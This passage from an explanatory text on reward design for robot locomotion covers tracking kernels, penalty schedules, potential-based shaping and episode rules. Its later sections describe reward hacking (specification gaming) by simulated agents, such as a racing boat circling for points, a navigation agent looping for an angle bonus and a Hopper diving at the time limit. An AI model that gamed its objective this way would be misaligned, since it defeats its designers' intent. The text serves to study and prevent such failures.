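where the error is in metres per second. This bell-shaped function, known as a tracking kernel, gives 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows:

| Error (m/s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The reward can't go below zero, so a robot with poor tracking gains nothing by ending the episode, whereas it can under a plain squared penalty. But the kernel is almost flat for both very large and very small errors. A robot that is 1.5 metres per second too slow gains almost no reward by speeding up a little, and a robot that drifts at 0.1 metres per second loses only 4 per cent of the reward. Standing still also earns a good deal when the commanded speed is low. At a command of 0.5 metres per second, it earns 37 per cent of the maximum.

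*A Walk in the Park* (2022), in which a real four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, used a different shape. Its reward was constant inside a target range of speeds and fell linearly to zero outside it. The first version measured speed along the robot's own forward axis, which points at the floor when the body tips forward, so the robot learned to dive onto its head. The researchers fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

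Tracking rewards arrive immediately, which probably explains why they work with heavy discounting. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found that γ = 0.97 helped with simple velocity tracking. At that setting, a reward 23 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. They used 0.99 for copying recorded human motion. The 2019 ANYmal experiments discounted much less, with a half-life of almost six seconds. A half-life of about two seconds trained nearly equal policies, but the robot's standing posture looked less natural.

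Tracking the command is only part of a typical reward. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms in 2021, and the same nine for every terrain:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match commanded forward and sideways speed (kernel) | 1 | the task |
| Match commanded turning rate (kernel) | 0.5 | the task |
| Vertical speed, squared | −4 | stop bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | keep the body steady |
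| Joint velocities and accelerations, squared | −0.001 | smooth motion |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | save effort |
| Changes in the joint targets, squared | −0.25 | avoid jerky commands |
| Collisions of knees, shanks or feet with obstacles | −0.001 each | protect the robot |
| Time each foot spends in the air beyond 0.5 s | 2 | longer steps |

The weights are hard to compare because the quantities have different units. Torque has the smallest weight, but if each of the 12 joints applies 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for perfect tracking.

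### Penalties that start small

Penalties on effort and jerky motion can push a robot back to standing still. The ANYmal researchers found that low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural motion, while high ones made the robot stand still. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same thing on a smaller robot, which learned to ignore the speed command because standing satisfies several penalty terms perfectly.

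Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the command is 1 metre per second, and compare a robot that stands, a beginner that lurches along, and a robot that walks well:

| Behaviour | Tracking reward | Penalties at full weight | Total at full weight | Total at 30 per cent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Lurches | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Walks well | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

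At full weight, walking well gets by far the highest reward, but a robot that stands has to go through stages with lower reward to get there. At 30 per cent weight, each stage gets a higher reward than the last.

The usual remedy is to raise the penalties during training. The ANYmal researchers multiplied every cost except those for the task itself by a factor k, starting at 0.3, and replaced k with k^0.997 after each update. The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.61 after 300 and 0.9 after about 810. They advised choosing the starting value by watching whether the robot stands still in the first hundred updates. The Solo12 researchers started at zero and raised the factor linearly to 1. Seo and colleagues tied the penalties to the robot's progress, raising them as its episodes grew longer.

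Designers can also do the reverse, starting with extra rewards and fading them out. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) starts a humanoid's training under tilted gravity, which acts like a downhill slope. During this stage, an extra term rewards forward speed only within a band. The lower limit means standing or moving backwards earns nothing from the term, and the upper limit stops the robot from earning more by accelerating down the slope. Another temporary term penalises having both feet off the ground. Both terms shrink to zero as gravity returns to normal, leaving the ordinary speed-tracking reward.

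*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt reward changes during training give the network that estimates future reward a moving target, and that the policy may end up suited to an intermediate stage. It recommends testing against the final task metric throughout and logging each reward term separately. Separate logs would immediately expose the standing robot in the table above, because it scores perfectly on the penalty terms but earns almost no tracking reward.

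### From twenty terms to fewer than ten

Reward functions tend to grow because designers add a term each time a robot does something they don't want. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) recorded this process for Digit, a full-size humanoid. They began with terms that rewarded matching the commanded velocity and orientation, but the robot matched both by hopping on two feet.

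Five changes each turned the hop into a walk: a reward for torso height, a clock that sets when each foot should be down, a change in the exploration noise, a reward for switching feet, and a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground. The one-foot reward was the most reliable and needed no tuning. It gives a point at each time step if the robot has stood on a single foot at any time in the last 0.2 seconds, which allows a brief overlap when both feet are down.

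For standing, van Marum and colleagues gave the full point whatever the feet were doing and let the other terms favour standing still. They did not reward keeping both feet on the ground, because a robot that is pushed sometimes has to step to stay up, and that would penalise the step. The reward with these terms was enough to train a working controller in simulation. They then added terms for foot placement, arm position, smoothness and effort, mainly so that the policy would also work on the real robot, bringing the total to about a dozen.

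Many rewards are longer. Seo and colleagues describe 20 or more terms as the traditional practice for humanoids, with detailed rules for posture, joint angles and foot placement. They argue that long lists are hard to tune and make training brittle. Their own list has fewer than ten terms:

- matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- lifting the swinging foot to a set height
- staying close to a default pose
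- keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed
- keeping the torso upright
- changing commands smoothly
- an alive bonus

The episode ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground. During training, about one speed command in five is zero, so the robot also learns to stand still. The method simulates thousands of robots on a single graphics card, and in 15 minutes it trained two humanoid robot models to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes. The researchers also ran policies trained this way on the physical robots.

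It is unclear how much of this speed comes from the shorter reward, because the researchers didn't train with a 20-term reward for comparison. They kept the reward the same while comparing algorithms and settings, and their two algorithms, which reuse old experience, beat PPO by a wide margin. Their results do show that fewer than ten terms can be enough for a humanoid, and that the same short list works on two robots and with three algorithms. A short list also makes it quicker to try different weights.

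Rewards with many terms remain in use. *Shape Your Body* (2026) trains walking with 23 terms: two tracking rewards, two alive rewards and 19 penalties. The project optimises the robot's body along with its controller, so the researchers average the joint and foot penalties over the number of joints and feet. Otherwise, a body with more joints would be penalised more for the same quality of movement.

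Its researchers took a different approach to the standing problem a few months later. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, wanted a reward that a humanoid could compute while learning on the real machine. A robot has no direct measurement of its own speed, so a velocity-tracking reward needs either a motion-capture system or an estimate that may be wrong. Its inertial sensor does measure acceleration. The program therefore converts the commanded speed into a goal acceleration g and compares it with the measured acceleration α. It smooths both, since a walking body speeds up and slows down within every footstep. The reward along one direction is

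r = α · (2g − α) / α_max² = ( g² − (α − g)² ) / α_max²

The right-hand form is a squared error, shifted so that a robot that doesn't accelerate earns zero. If the goal is the maximum of 0.75 metres per second squared, a robot that matches it earns 1, one that reaches half of it earns 0.75, and one that accelerates backwards at half the goal rate earns −1.25.

A robot walking at a steady speed doesn't accelerate either, so the reward needs a second term for holding the target speed, which the program estimates by adding up the accelerations. This term is a kernel like the one Rudin and colleagues use, but its width grows with the commanded speed. Once the target has reached the commanded speed, a robot that stands still earns about 2 per cent of the maximum, whatever that speed is. Under the fixed kernel in the earlier table, it earns 37 per cent when the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per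 second.

In simulation, two humanoid models learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of experience from a single robot, falling about 440 times. Without stiff joint control and mirrored copies of the training data, only half of the runs learned to walk within 83 minutes, and the robots fell more than 2,000 times on average. Bohlinger and Peters kept the acceleration reward in every variant, so the 81 per cent drop in falls is due to the joint control and the mirrored data. They did not test whether the reward speeds up learning. The simulated sensor had no errors. On a real robot, small errors in acceleration would build up in the speed estimate, and the researchers expect the speed-holding term to work less well.

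### Varied terrain instead of more terms

Heess and colleagues argued in 2017 that a simple reward can be enough if the training terrain is demanding. On a flat floor, many odd gaits score about as well as a good one, and small details of the reward determine which gait the agent learns. Most of the odd gaits fail at hurdles and gaps, so a good gait earns much more there.

"Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments" tested three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The reward was mostly forward speed, with no term for jumping, crouching or turning. Each episode had a newly generated course of hurdles, gaps, overhead platforms, walls or uneven ground, and the robots received measurements of the terrain ahead. The two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged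 robot learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for moving forward.

Varied courses also helped the robots learn. A robot can learn from a hurdle only if it sometimes clears one by luck, which almost never happens when all the hurdles are tall. Robots improved faster when the hurdles rose gradually than when high and low ones were mixed. Robots trained on hurdles also tended to cope better than those trained on flat ground when the friction, slope or motor strength changed.

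However, the rewards specified more than the argument suggests. The planar walker's reward included terms for keeping its torso upright and about 1.2 metres above its feet, which already determined much of its posture. The humanoid results were also mixed. Heess and colleagues reported that the humanoid tended to exploit gaps in the task or get stuck in local optima, and that the outcome was sensitive to the reward, the termination rule and the random starting weights. Some runs produced good gaits, while others produced gaits they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory".

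Later work fits this split between four-legged and two-legged robots. With four legs, a short reward usually produces a recognisable gait. *A Walk in the Park* got natural-looking walking from a simple speed reward, although the researchers also credit their choice of observations and commands. Rudin and colleagues' four-legged robots always settled on a trot, even though no term rewarded trotting. Two-legged robots need more guidance from the reward. Digit hopped, and when Rudin and colleagues moved their reward to the two-legged Cassie, the robot walked only after they added a term for standing on one foot.

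Rudin and colleagues trained their trotting robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but still had to tune the reward weights before the robots could leave the simulator. Until they did, they often saw a dragging leg or a body held too high or too low. The varied terrain taught the robots to climb stairs, but a robot can climb stairs in simulation with a gait that would damage real hardware. The ANYmal researchers estimated that tuning takes about two days for walking, for someone who knows both the task and the method, and about a week for getting up after a fall, where safety concerns such as hard impacts were difficult to express as costs.

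Van Marum and colleagues ran one of the few tests that compare a looser reward with a more prescriptive one on the same physical robot, Digit. They compared their one-foot reward with a clock-based reward that fixes the timing of each step. When they pulled the robot with a weight on a rope, using forces of up to about half its body weight, the one-foot policy recovered better from forward and backward pulls. The clock-based policy kept closer to the commanded speed. At a command of 1 metre per second, it averaged 1.04 and the one-foot policy averaged 1.13. Both policies used more energy than the manufacturer's controller.

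The one-foot policy also sometimes withstood a strong sideways pull but failed under a weaker one. The researchers kept the same reward and retrained with simulated pushes that were gentler, longer and more like those in the test, and with commands that lasted longer. The new policy stayed up in every trial.

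## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Shaping is extra reward that guides learning towards the task. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach a distant place often adds a bonus for getting closer. If there is no penalty for moving away, the robot can collect more reward by moving back and forth without ever arriving.

The standard example is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent first to balance and then to ride to a goal. Balancing needed no bonus. According to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), the agent chose how to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, and its only reward signal was a punishment for falling. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000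 seconds. Because it fell often, the punishment was informative from the start. The riding stage needed shaping because a beginner almost never reaches a distant goal by luck.

The blog post *Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021) describes a bicycle-riding agent that earned a bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode away. A circling bicycle approaches the goal during part of every lap, so circling earned more than reaching the goal.

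Suppose each time step moves the bicycle one metre and the bonus is one point per metre gained. At γ = 0.99, riding one metre forward and one metre back forever is worth about 50 points, while a straight ride from 10 metres away earns about 10 points in bonuses. The best policy never arrives unless arriving itself is worth more than about 49 points.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to one cause and gave a form of bonus that avoids it. The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to every state. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

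F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ the designer chose. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over an attempt:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next one. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which no command can change. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy from that start by the same amount, so the best policy and the ranking of all the others stay the same.

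The table applies this to a loop of 1 metre out and 1 metre back, starting 10 metres from the goal. For comparison, it includes a bicycle that stays in place for two steps.

| Two steps | Bonus for progress only | Potential difference, γ = 1 | Potential difference, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m towards the goal, 1 m back | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.199 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.199 |

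With the potential, the robot earns exactly as much for the loop as for staying put. Every two-step path back to the same place earns 0.199, so the reward doesn't favour doing nothing over the other paths.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus not based on a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which is harmless. Some other bonuses are safe in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. With a potential, the designer can be sure the bonus is safe without knowing the physics.

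### Good and bad potentials

Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some help the agent learn far more than others. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would collect from each state. Suppose the bicycle earns one point for reaching the goal and nothing else. From 10 metres away, the best return is 0.99⁹, or 0.914. With the best return as the potential, a step towards the goal earns 0, staying put earns −0.009 and a step back earns −0.018. The agent can therefore tell which command is best from the next reward alone.

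Nobody knows this function at the outset, because computing it means solving the task, but an approximation can still help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that took a potential from simulation and learned on hardware with a discount factor of zero, so the agent considered only the immediate reward. When the potential was too inaccurate, learning required a higher discount factor.

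Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what the potential does inside a learner. Many algorithms keep an estimate of future reward and correct it after each step. Wiewiora proved that for several of them, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting the estimates at higher or lower values given by Φ. The reason is visible in the correction that a typical learner computes, where V is its estimate of future reward:

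r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V + Φ](s′) − [V + Φ](s)

The learner behaves as if its value estimate were V + Φ. A good potential Φ therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one adds errors that the learner must correct.

### Falls, time limits and the alive bonus

When a simulated robot falls, the episode ends before γᵀ has shrunk to zero. The leftover term γᵀ·Φ(s_T) then depends on where and when the robot fell, which its commands affect.

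Shaping favours a short sprint and an early fall if the potential is the number of metres the Humanoid has covered and the designer leaves it at that value when the robot falls. At γ = 0.99, a robot that runs 2.25 metres and falls at step 50 earns a discounted total of 1.36 points of shaping reward. One that runs 9 metres and falls at step 200 earns 1.21, and one that walks 15 metres in 1,000 steps earns less than 0.001.

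The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. The robot that falls at 9 metres then receives −9 on its last step, which cancels the shaping reward it had collected. All three robots end up with a total shaping reward of zero.

Episodes cut off by a time limit need different treatment, because the usual correction already adds the learner's estimate of future reward at the cut-off. Under potential-based shaping, a correct estimate is lower by exactly Φ(s_T), so the leftover term cancels. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off as well would bring the error back. Without discounting (γ = 1), the leftover term never shrinks, and the guarantee holds only for tasks that always end. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* accordingly leave one state out of the definition in this case.

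An alive bonus of b points a step is almost a potential-based reward, since a constant potential of −b / (1 − γ) also gives b points for each step on which the robot stays up. The two differ when the robot falls. The potential must then become zero, so the formula gives b / (1 − γ) points on the last step, which exactly cancels out the bonuses the robot loses by falling. The ordinary alive bonus teaches balance because it changes which behaviour is best, and adding this final reward would remove that effect.

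That change can be for the worse. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle agent that earns a bonus for balancing instead of for making progress. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the total balancing reward can exceed the reward for arriving, and the best policy is again to ride in circles.

### An angle bonus with a gap in it

Designers still repeat the mistake from the bicycle example, often in subtler forms. The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* also went round in circles instead of finishing its race. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) give a full before-and-after comparison of one such case, in which they trained a simulated agent to navigate indoors to the place shown in a photograph. The agent moved in steps of 25 centimetres, turned 30 degrees at a time and had to stop within a metre of the goal.

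The reward function from a method called ZER gave the agent 5 points for stopping close enough to the goal and 5 more for facing the goal when it stopped. At each step, the function added the metres gained towards the goal, which is a potential difference and cancels over a loop, and subtracted 0.01 points. Within one metre of the goal, it also added the reduction, in radians, in the agent's angle to the goal.

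The agent exploited the fact that the shaping reward applied only within a set radius of the goal. It entered the circle facing away from the goal, turned towards it and collected the bonus. It then left the circle, turned away where there was no penalty for doing so, and came back. A full half-turn towards the goal gives 3.14 points, so four of them earn more than the 10 points for finishing correctly. The time penalty for each lap is tiny by comparison.

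Yadav and colleagues fixed this by defining the angle everywhere. Inside the radius it was the true angle to the goal, and outside it was always π, as if the agent were facing directly away. The bonus at every step became the old angle minus the new one. An agent that leaves the circle now loses all the bonus it gained inside.

| Agent | Reward | Attempts that reached the goal | Score for short routes |
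|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image network, untrained at the start | old | 60.6% | 27.9 |
| Smaller image network, untrained at the start | corrected | 59.9% | 33.5 |
| Larger image network, pretrained on indoor images | old | 76.5% | 44.1 |
| Larger image network, pretrained on indoor images | corrected | 82.0% | 58.7 |

The score for short routes counts only successful attempts and gives more for direct paths, so it drops when an agent wanders. For the larger agent, the old reward worked for about the first 300 million steps of a 500-million-step run. Then the training reward rose sharply while success and route scores on unseen buildings fell sharply. The researchers reported each agent at the checkpoint with its highest success rate, so the table understates how much performance had fallen by the end of training.

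The corrected angle term isn't a strict case of the theorem, because it leaves out the discount and doesn't reset the angle when the agent stops. An agent that finishes facing the goal therefore keeps up to 3.14 points. That extra reward is for something the designers wanted, and the term can't reward repeated laps, which was the main fault.

### A test on a running humanoid

Most early experiments with potential-based shaping used grid worlds or simple balancing tasks, and in many of them it sped up learning a great deal. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a harder problem, making a simulated MIT Humanoid with fixed arms and ten leg joints run at a commanded speed and turning rate. They ran 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel and trained with PPO for 1,000 updates, which took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

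They started from a baseline reward for tracking the commands, with penalties for effort, jerky commands, strained joints and falls. To this they added three common terms:

- keeping the torso upright
- keeping the torso 0.6 metres above the ground
- keeping the legs symmetrical and not twisted in or out

One set of runs used these terms directly, rewarding good posture at every step. Another used the same three quantities as potentials, rewarding improvements in posture and penalising deteriorations. A third used only the baseline reward. Each version had ten runs, and the researchers scored all of them on the baseline reward so that a larger shaping weight couldn't inflate the result.

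All three versions learned to run within the 1,000 updates. The potential version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, though the researchers called the advantage marginal. It was more consistent between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the baseline. Robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

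The robot's torso stayed at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct terms, almost exactly the 0.6-metre target, but settled at 0.639 metres with potentials. The designers had guessed at that target, and the robot trained with potentials was freer to depart from it.

Potential and direct shaping terms differed most clearly when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. The potential terms gave similar results across the range. Large direct weights made the robot sacrifice the running task for posture, and the upright-torso term did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway. At ten times its tuned value, that term's weight rises from 5 to 50, compared with 10 for matching the commanded speed.

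This is good evidence that potentials are easier to tune, but it doesn't test the exact theorem. Training was unstable with the discount in the formula, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. At 100 commands a second, posture changes little between steps, so the discount can turn a small improvement into a penalty. If the potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905, the discounted formula gives 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. Later steps make up for this in the sum, but the learner has to discover that from noisy data.

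Dropping the discount has a cost that can be calculated:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)·Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is the safe form, and the remainder is an ordinary direct reward at 1 per cent of the weight. In this experiment, the potential for an upright torso had a weight of 1, so the remainder is a direct reward with a weight of 0.01, compared with 5 in the direct version. Even at ten times the tuned value, the remainder's weight is only 0.1. The robot's insensitivity to the weights is therefore close to what we would expect from the algebra.

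The length of a time step also matters for these terms. Potential differences add up to the same total however many steps the simulator divides an attempt into, but the total from a direct bonus given at every step doubles when the number of steps doubles. The default scaling in mjlab therefore corrects the direct terms but shrinks the potential ones, as it does a termination penalty, so the designer has to raise their weights.

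### What a potential cannot fix

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but a robot with a limited training budget may never find that policy. A potential also preserves the ranking of bad policies, including those a learner gets stuck in. Under the Humanoid's default reward, a beginner's lurching attempt to walk earns less than standing still. Both attempts start in nearly the same posture, so a potential raises or lowers their returns by the same amount, and standing still continues to earn more. An exact policy-gradient learner would be just as stuck, because the potential doesn't change the advantages either.

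Real learners estimate advantages from short stretches of experience. Jeon and colleagues' robots gathered only 24 steps, about a quarter of a second, between updates and relied on a network to estimate everything later. A potential can help by improving that estimate, which can lead the learner to a different gait. The straighter legs in their experiment may be an example. The researchers think the inward stance helped the robots avoid falling early in training and then persisted, although the small direct remainder may also have contributed. The theorem does not guarantee that a potential will lead to a better gait.

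Adding a potential cannot repair a wrong base reward, because it preserves whatever behaviour the base reward makes best, even a bad one. Suppose a two-legged robot earns one point a step for moving at the commanded speed, whether it walks or drags itself along the ground. The designer adds a potential equal to torso height, which is 1.2 metres when walking and 0.2 metres when dragging. At γ = 0.99, a walking robot loses 0.012 points at every step. A dragging robot loses about 1.002 points when it drops to the ground and 0.002 a step from then on. Over an endless attempt, the discounted loss is exactly 1.2 points either way. A direct reward for torso height would put the walking robot about 100 points ahead. A designer who cares how the robot moves has to put that preference into the base reward.

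Robots do find such gaits. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward that depended only on torso speed. It learned to scoot along with the top of its torso on the ground. A four-legged robot with a similarly short reward learned to vibrate its legs. Both received returns close to those of a proper gait.

The experiment by Xing and colleagues shows how much a learned gait can change without any change in the reward, though it didn't test potentials. They used a planning controller to generate examples of upright walking, recomputed the reward for each example with the same formula, and made these examples a quarter of the stored experience from which the walker learned. The robot then walked upright in all five runs with each of two algorithms. When half or more of the data came from the controller, the gaits became irregular again.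 Because several of these versions reached similar returns, the researchers had to tell good gaits from bad by looking at the footsteps.

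## Loopholes in the reward terms and the episode rules

Xing and colleagues rewarded a walker only for speed, and it learned to scoot along on its torso. This gait exploited a loophole, a way to earn high reward without the behaviour the designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers and sorts the cases of reward hacking by where the fault lies. In some cases the reward is flawed, so the behaviour that earns the most is not the one the designer wanted. In others the reward is reasonable, but the environment (the simulator and its rules) allows a shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. A designer usually has to rewrite a flawed reward, whereas a gap in the environment needs a new rule or a bug fix.

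Dharna and colleagues note that the boundary between the reward and the environment is fuzzy, because together they define the task. In one of their cases, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek on a floor with no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fixed this in two ways, by adding walls around the playing area and a penalty for leaving it.

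The rule that ends a Humanoid's episode when its torso drops below one metre is just as hard to classify. It is part of the environment's code, but combined with the alive bonus it acts as a 500-point penalty for falling (at γ = 0.99), which a designer could instead write into the reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by counting the training environment as part of the task specification, so a fault in either the reward or the environment is a mistake in specifying the task.

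### Measures that miss the point

In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures built from connected blocks, with small control networks that drove their joints. According to Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, he wanted the creatures to move across land, so his program scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, kept the best and built the next generation from altered copies of them. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted to keep moving.

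When a rigid pole tips over, its centre moves sideways by half its length, so over the ten seconds a pole 4 metres tall averages 0.2 metres per second and one 10 metres tall averages 0.5, with no muscles or control. Every small increase in height raises the score, while a leg doesn't help until the creature also has a controller that swings it at the right moment. Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour. Without an alive bonus, Reda and colleagues' Walker2D learned to fall forward for the burst of speed.

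Sims closed this loophole in the score by changing how the episode began. Before the ten-second test, his program let each creature collapse, with no friction and no muscle force, until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. A tall creature then started the test lying down and could not gain speed by falling.

Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures to jump, ran into two loopholes in a row. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored almost ten times higher. Each was an extremely tall pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground,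 fell head first and swung the foot into the air, and the height of the foot counted as the jump.

Sims had scored jumps by the height of whichever part was lowest at that moment. Neither a tower nor a toppling pole can raise that score, because part of it is always close to the ground. Krcah's version differs by only a few words. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same kind of loophole in a task where a robot arm was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the brick upside down instead.

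The boat in the computer game CoastRunners is the best-known example of a reward that doesn't match the intended goal. Players aim to finish a race, but the score also goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent that OpenAI trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably would not have circled if the course had had no lagoon or a different layout of targets. Reading the reward function alone would therefore not reveal the loophole, which also depends on the targets reappearing. A bonus for each footstep would have the same fault, because a walking robot could keep collecting it by stepping on the spot.

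### Taking away the rule against falling

Most walking benchmarks end the episode when the torso drops too low. According to Dharna and colleagues, this rule saves computing time and also helps the robot learn. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes about until time runs out, losing points for the effort. Those lost points lower the value of the good steps before the fall. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this.

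The rule also forbids every gait that keeps the torso low, which is easy to overlook if the rule seems meant mainly to save time. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, ends episodes when any part other than a foot touches the ground and states that one purpose is to stop the policy from exploiting postures that aren't upright.

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, searched for many different gaits instead of a single fast one. Their program sorts policies into a grid according to how much of the time each foot is on the ground:

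contact share of a foot = steps on which it touches the ground / steps in the episode

For the Humanoid, the two axes of the grid are the share of time each foot is on the ground. Each cell keeps the best policy found so far with that combination, judged by the usual reward for moving forward and staying stable with little effort. One cell, for example, holds a jumping gait with the left foot down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

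Their search filled almost 99 per cent of the grid. The intermediate policies they saved from ordinary PPO filled less than 1 per cent, although the best one scored about the same (9,651 against 9,677). Many of the gaits in a full grid score poorly, but a designer who trains one policy with PPO still sees very little of what the reward and the body allow.

Batra and colleagues then removed the torso-height rule. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had expected the corner of the grid where neither foot touches the ground to be unreachable, but the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, as if it were gliding, so each foot's contact share was close to zero.

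Lehman and colleagues describe a similar, earlier case in which Antoine Cully's team used a grid of this kind, with one dimension for each foot, to build a stock of gaits that a six-legged robot could fall back on if damaged. The team assumed that no gait could fill the cell where all six feet stay off the ground. The simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

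Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among valid solutions that went beyond what researchers expected, while Dharna and colleagues list the hip slide, a nearly identical behaviour, among exploits of a weak environment. A gait without feet is useful to a team that wants a robot to keep going with broken legs but not to one that wants a humanoid to walk, so whether it counts as a solution or an exploit depends on the team's purpose.

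The grid search looks for gaits in every cell, including the cell for moving without using the feet, so we can't infer from the hip slide how often ordinary training would produce it. But the scooting walker came from ordinary training with a speed reward, so a learner can end up on the ground without a search for variety.

The rule for ending an episode can also be probabilistic. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a robot to cross obstacles, once the body tips more than 63 degrees from upright, the episode has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. This gives the robot a hundred steps on average to recover its balance. A robot that takes 20 steps to right itself has an 82 per cent chance of surviving.

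A soft rule also punishes a low gait less than an immediate end to the episode does. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns one point a step forever has a discounted return of 100. If it stays tipped over but keeps earning that point, the 1 per cent risk of termination at each step reduces the return to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Ending the episode immediately would reduce it to zero. The controller's reward therefore needs other terms to discourage lying down, and it does include a penalty for contact by the wrong parts of the body.

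### Diving at the final whistle

Time limits create a different loophole. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues gave the Hopper the time remaining as an extra input. It hopped forward efficiently, then leapt and fell just before the end of the episode, which they called a "photo finish".

The leap works because a fall only loses the robot the rewards it would have earned afterwards. A body in free fall takes about a third of a second, or 40 of the Hopper's time steps, to drop half a metre. If the robot leaps that close to the end of the episode and its torso stays within the limits until then, it loses no reward by falling and earns more for the extra distance.

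Whether this counts as a loophole depends on the task. The leap appeared in episodes of 300 steps, and it is the right behavior for a robot that has to get as far as possible in 2.4 seconds. But a robot meant to keep hopping would crash every 2.4 seconds. Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the robot the time remaining only when the real task has a deadline, and otherwise leaving it out and using bootstrapping. A Hopper trained this way, on episodes of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or more than two hours.

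### A tracking reward that is flat at zero

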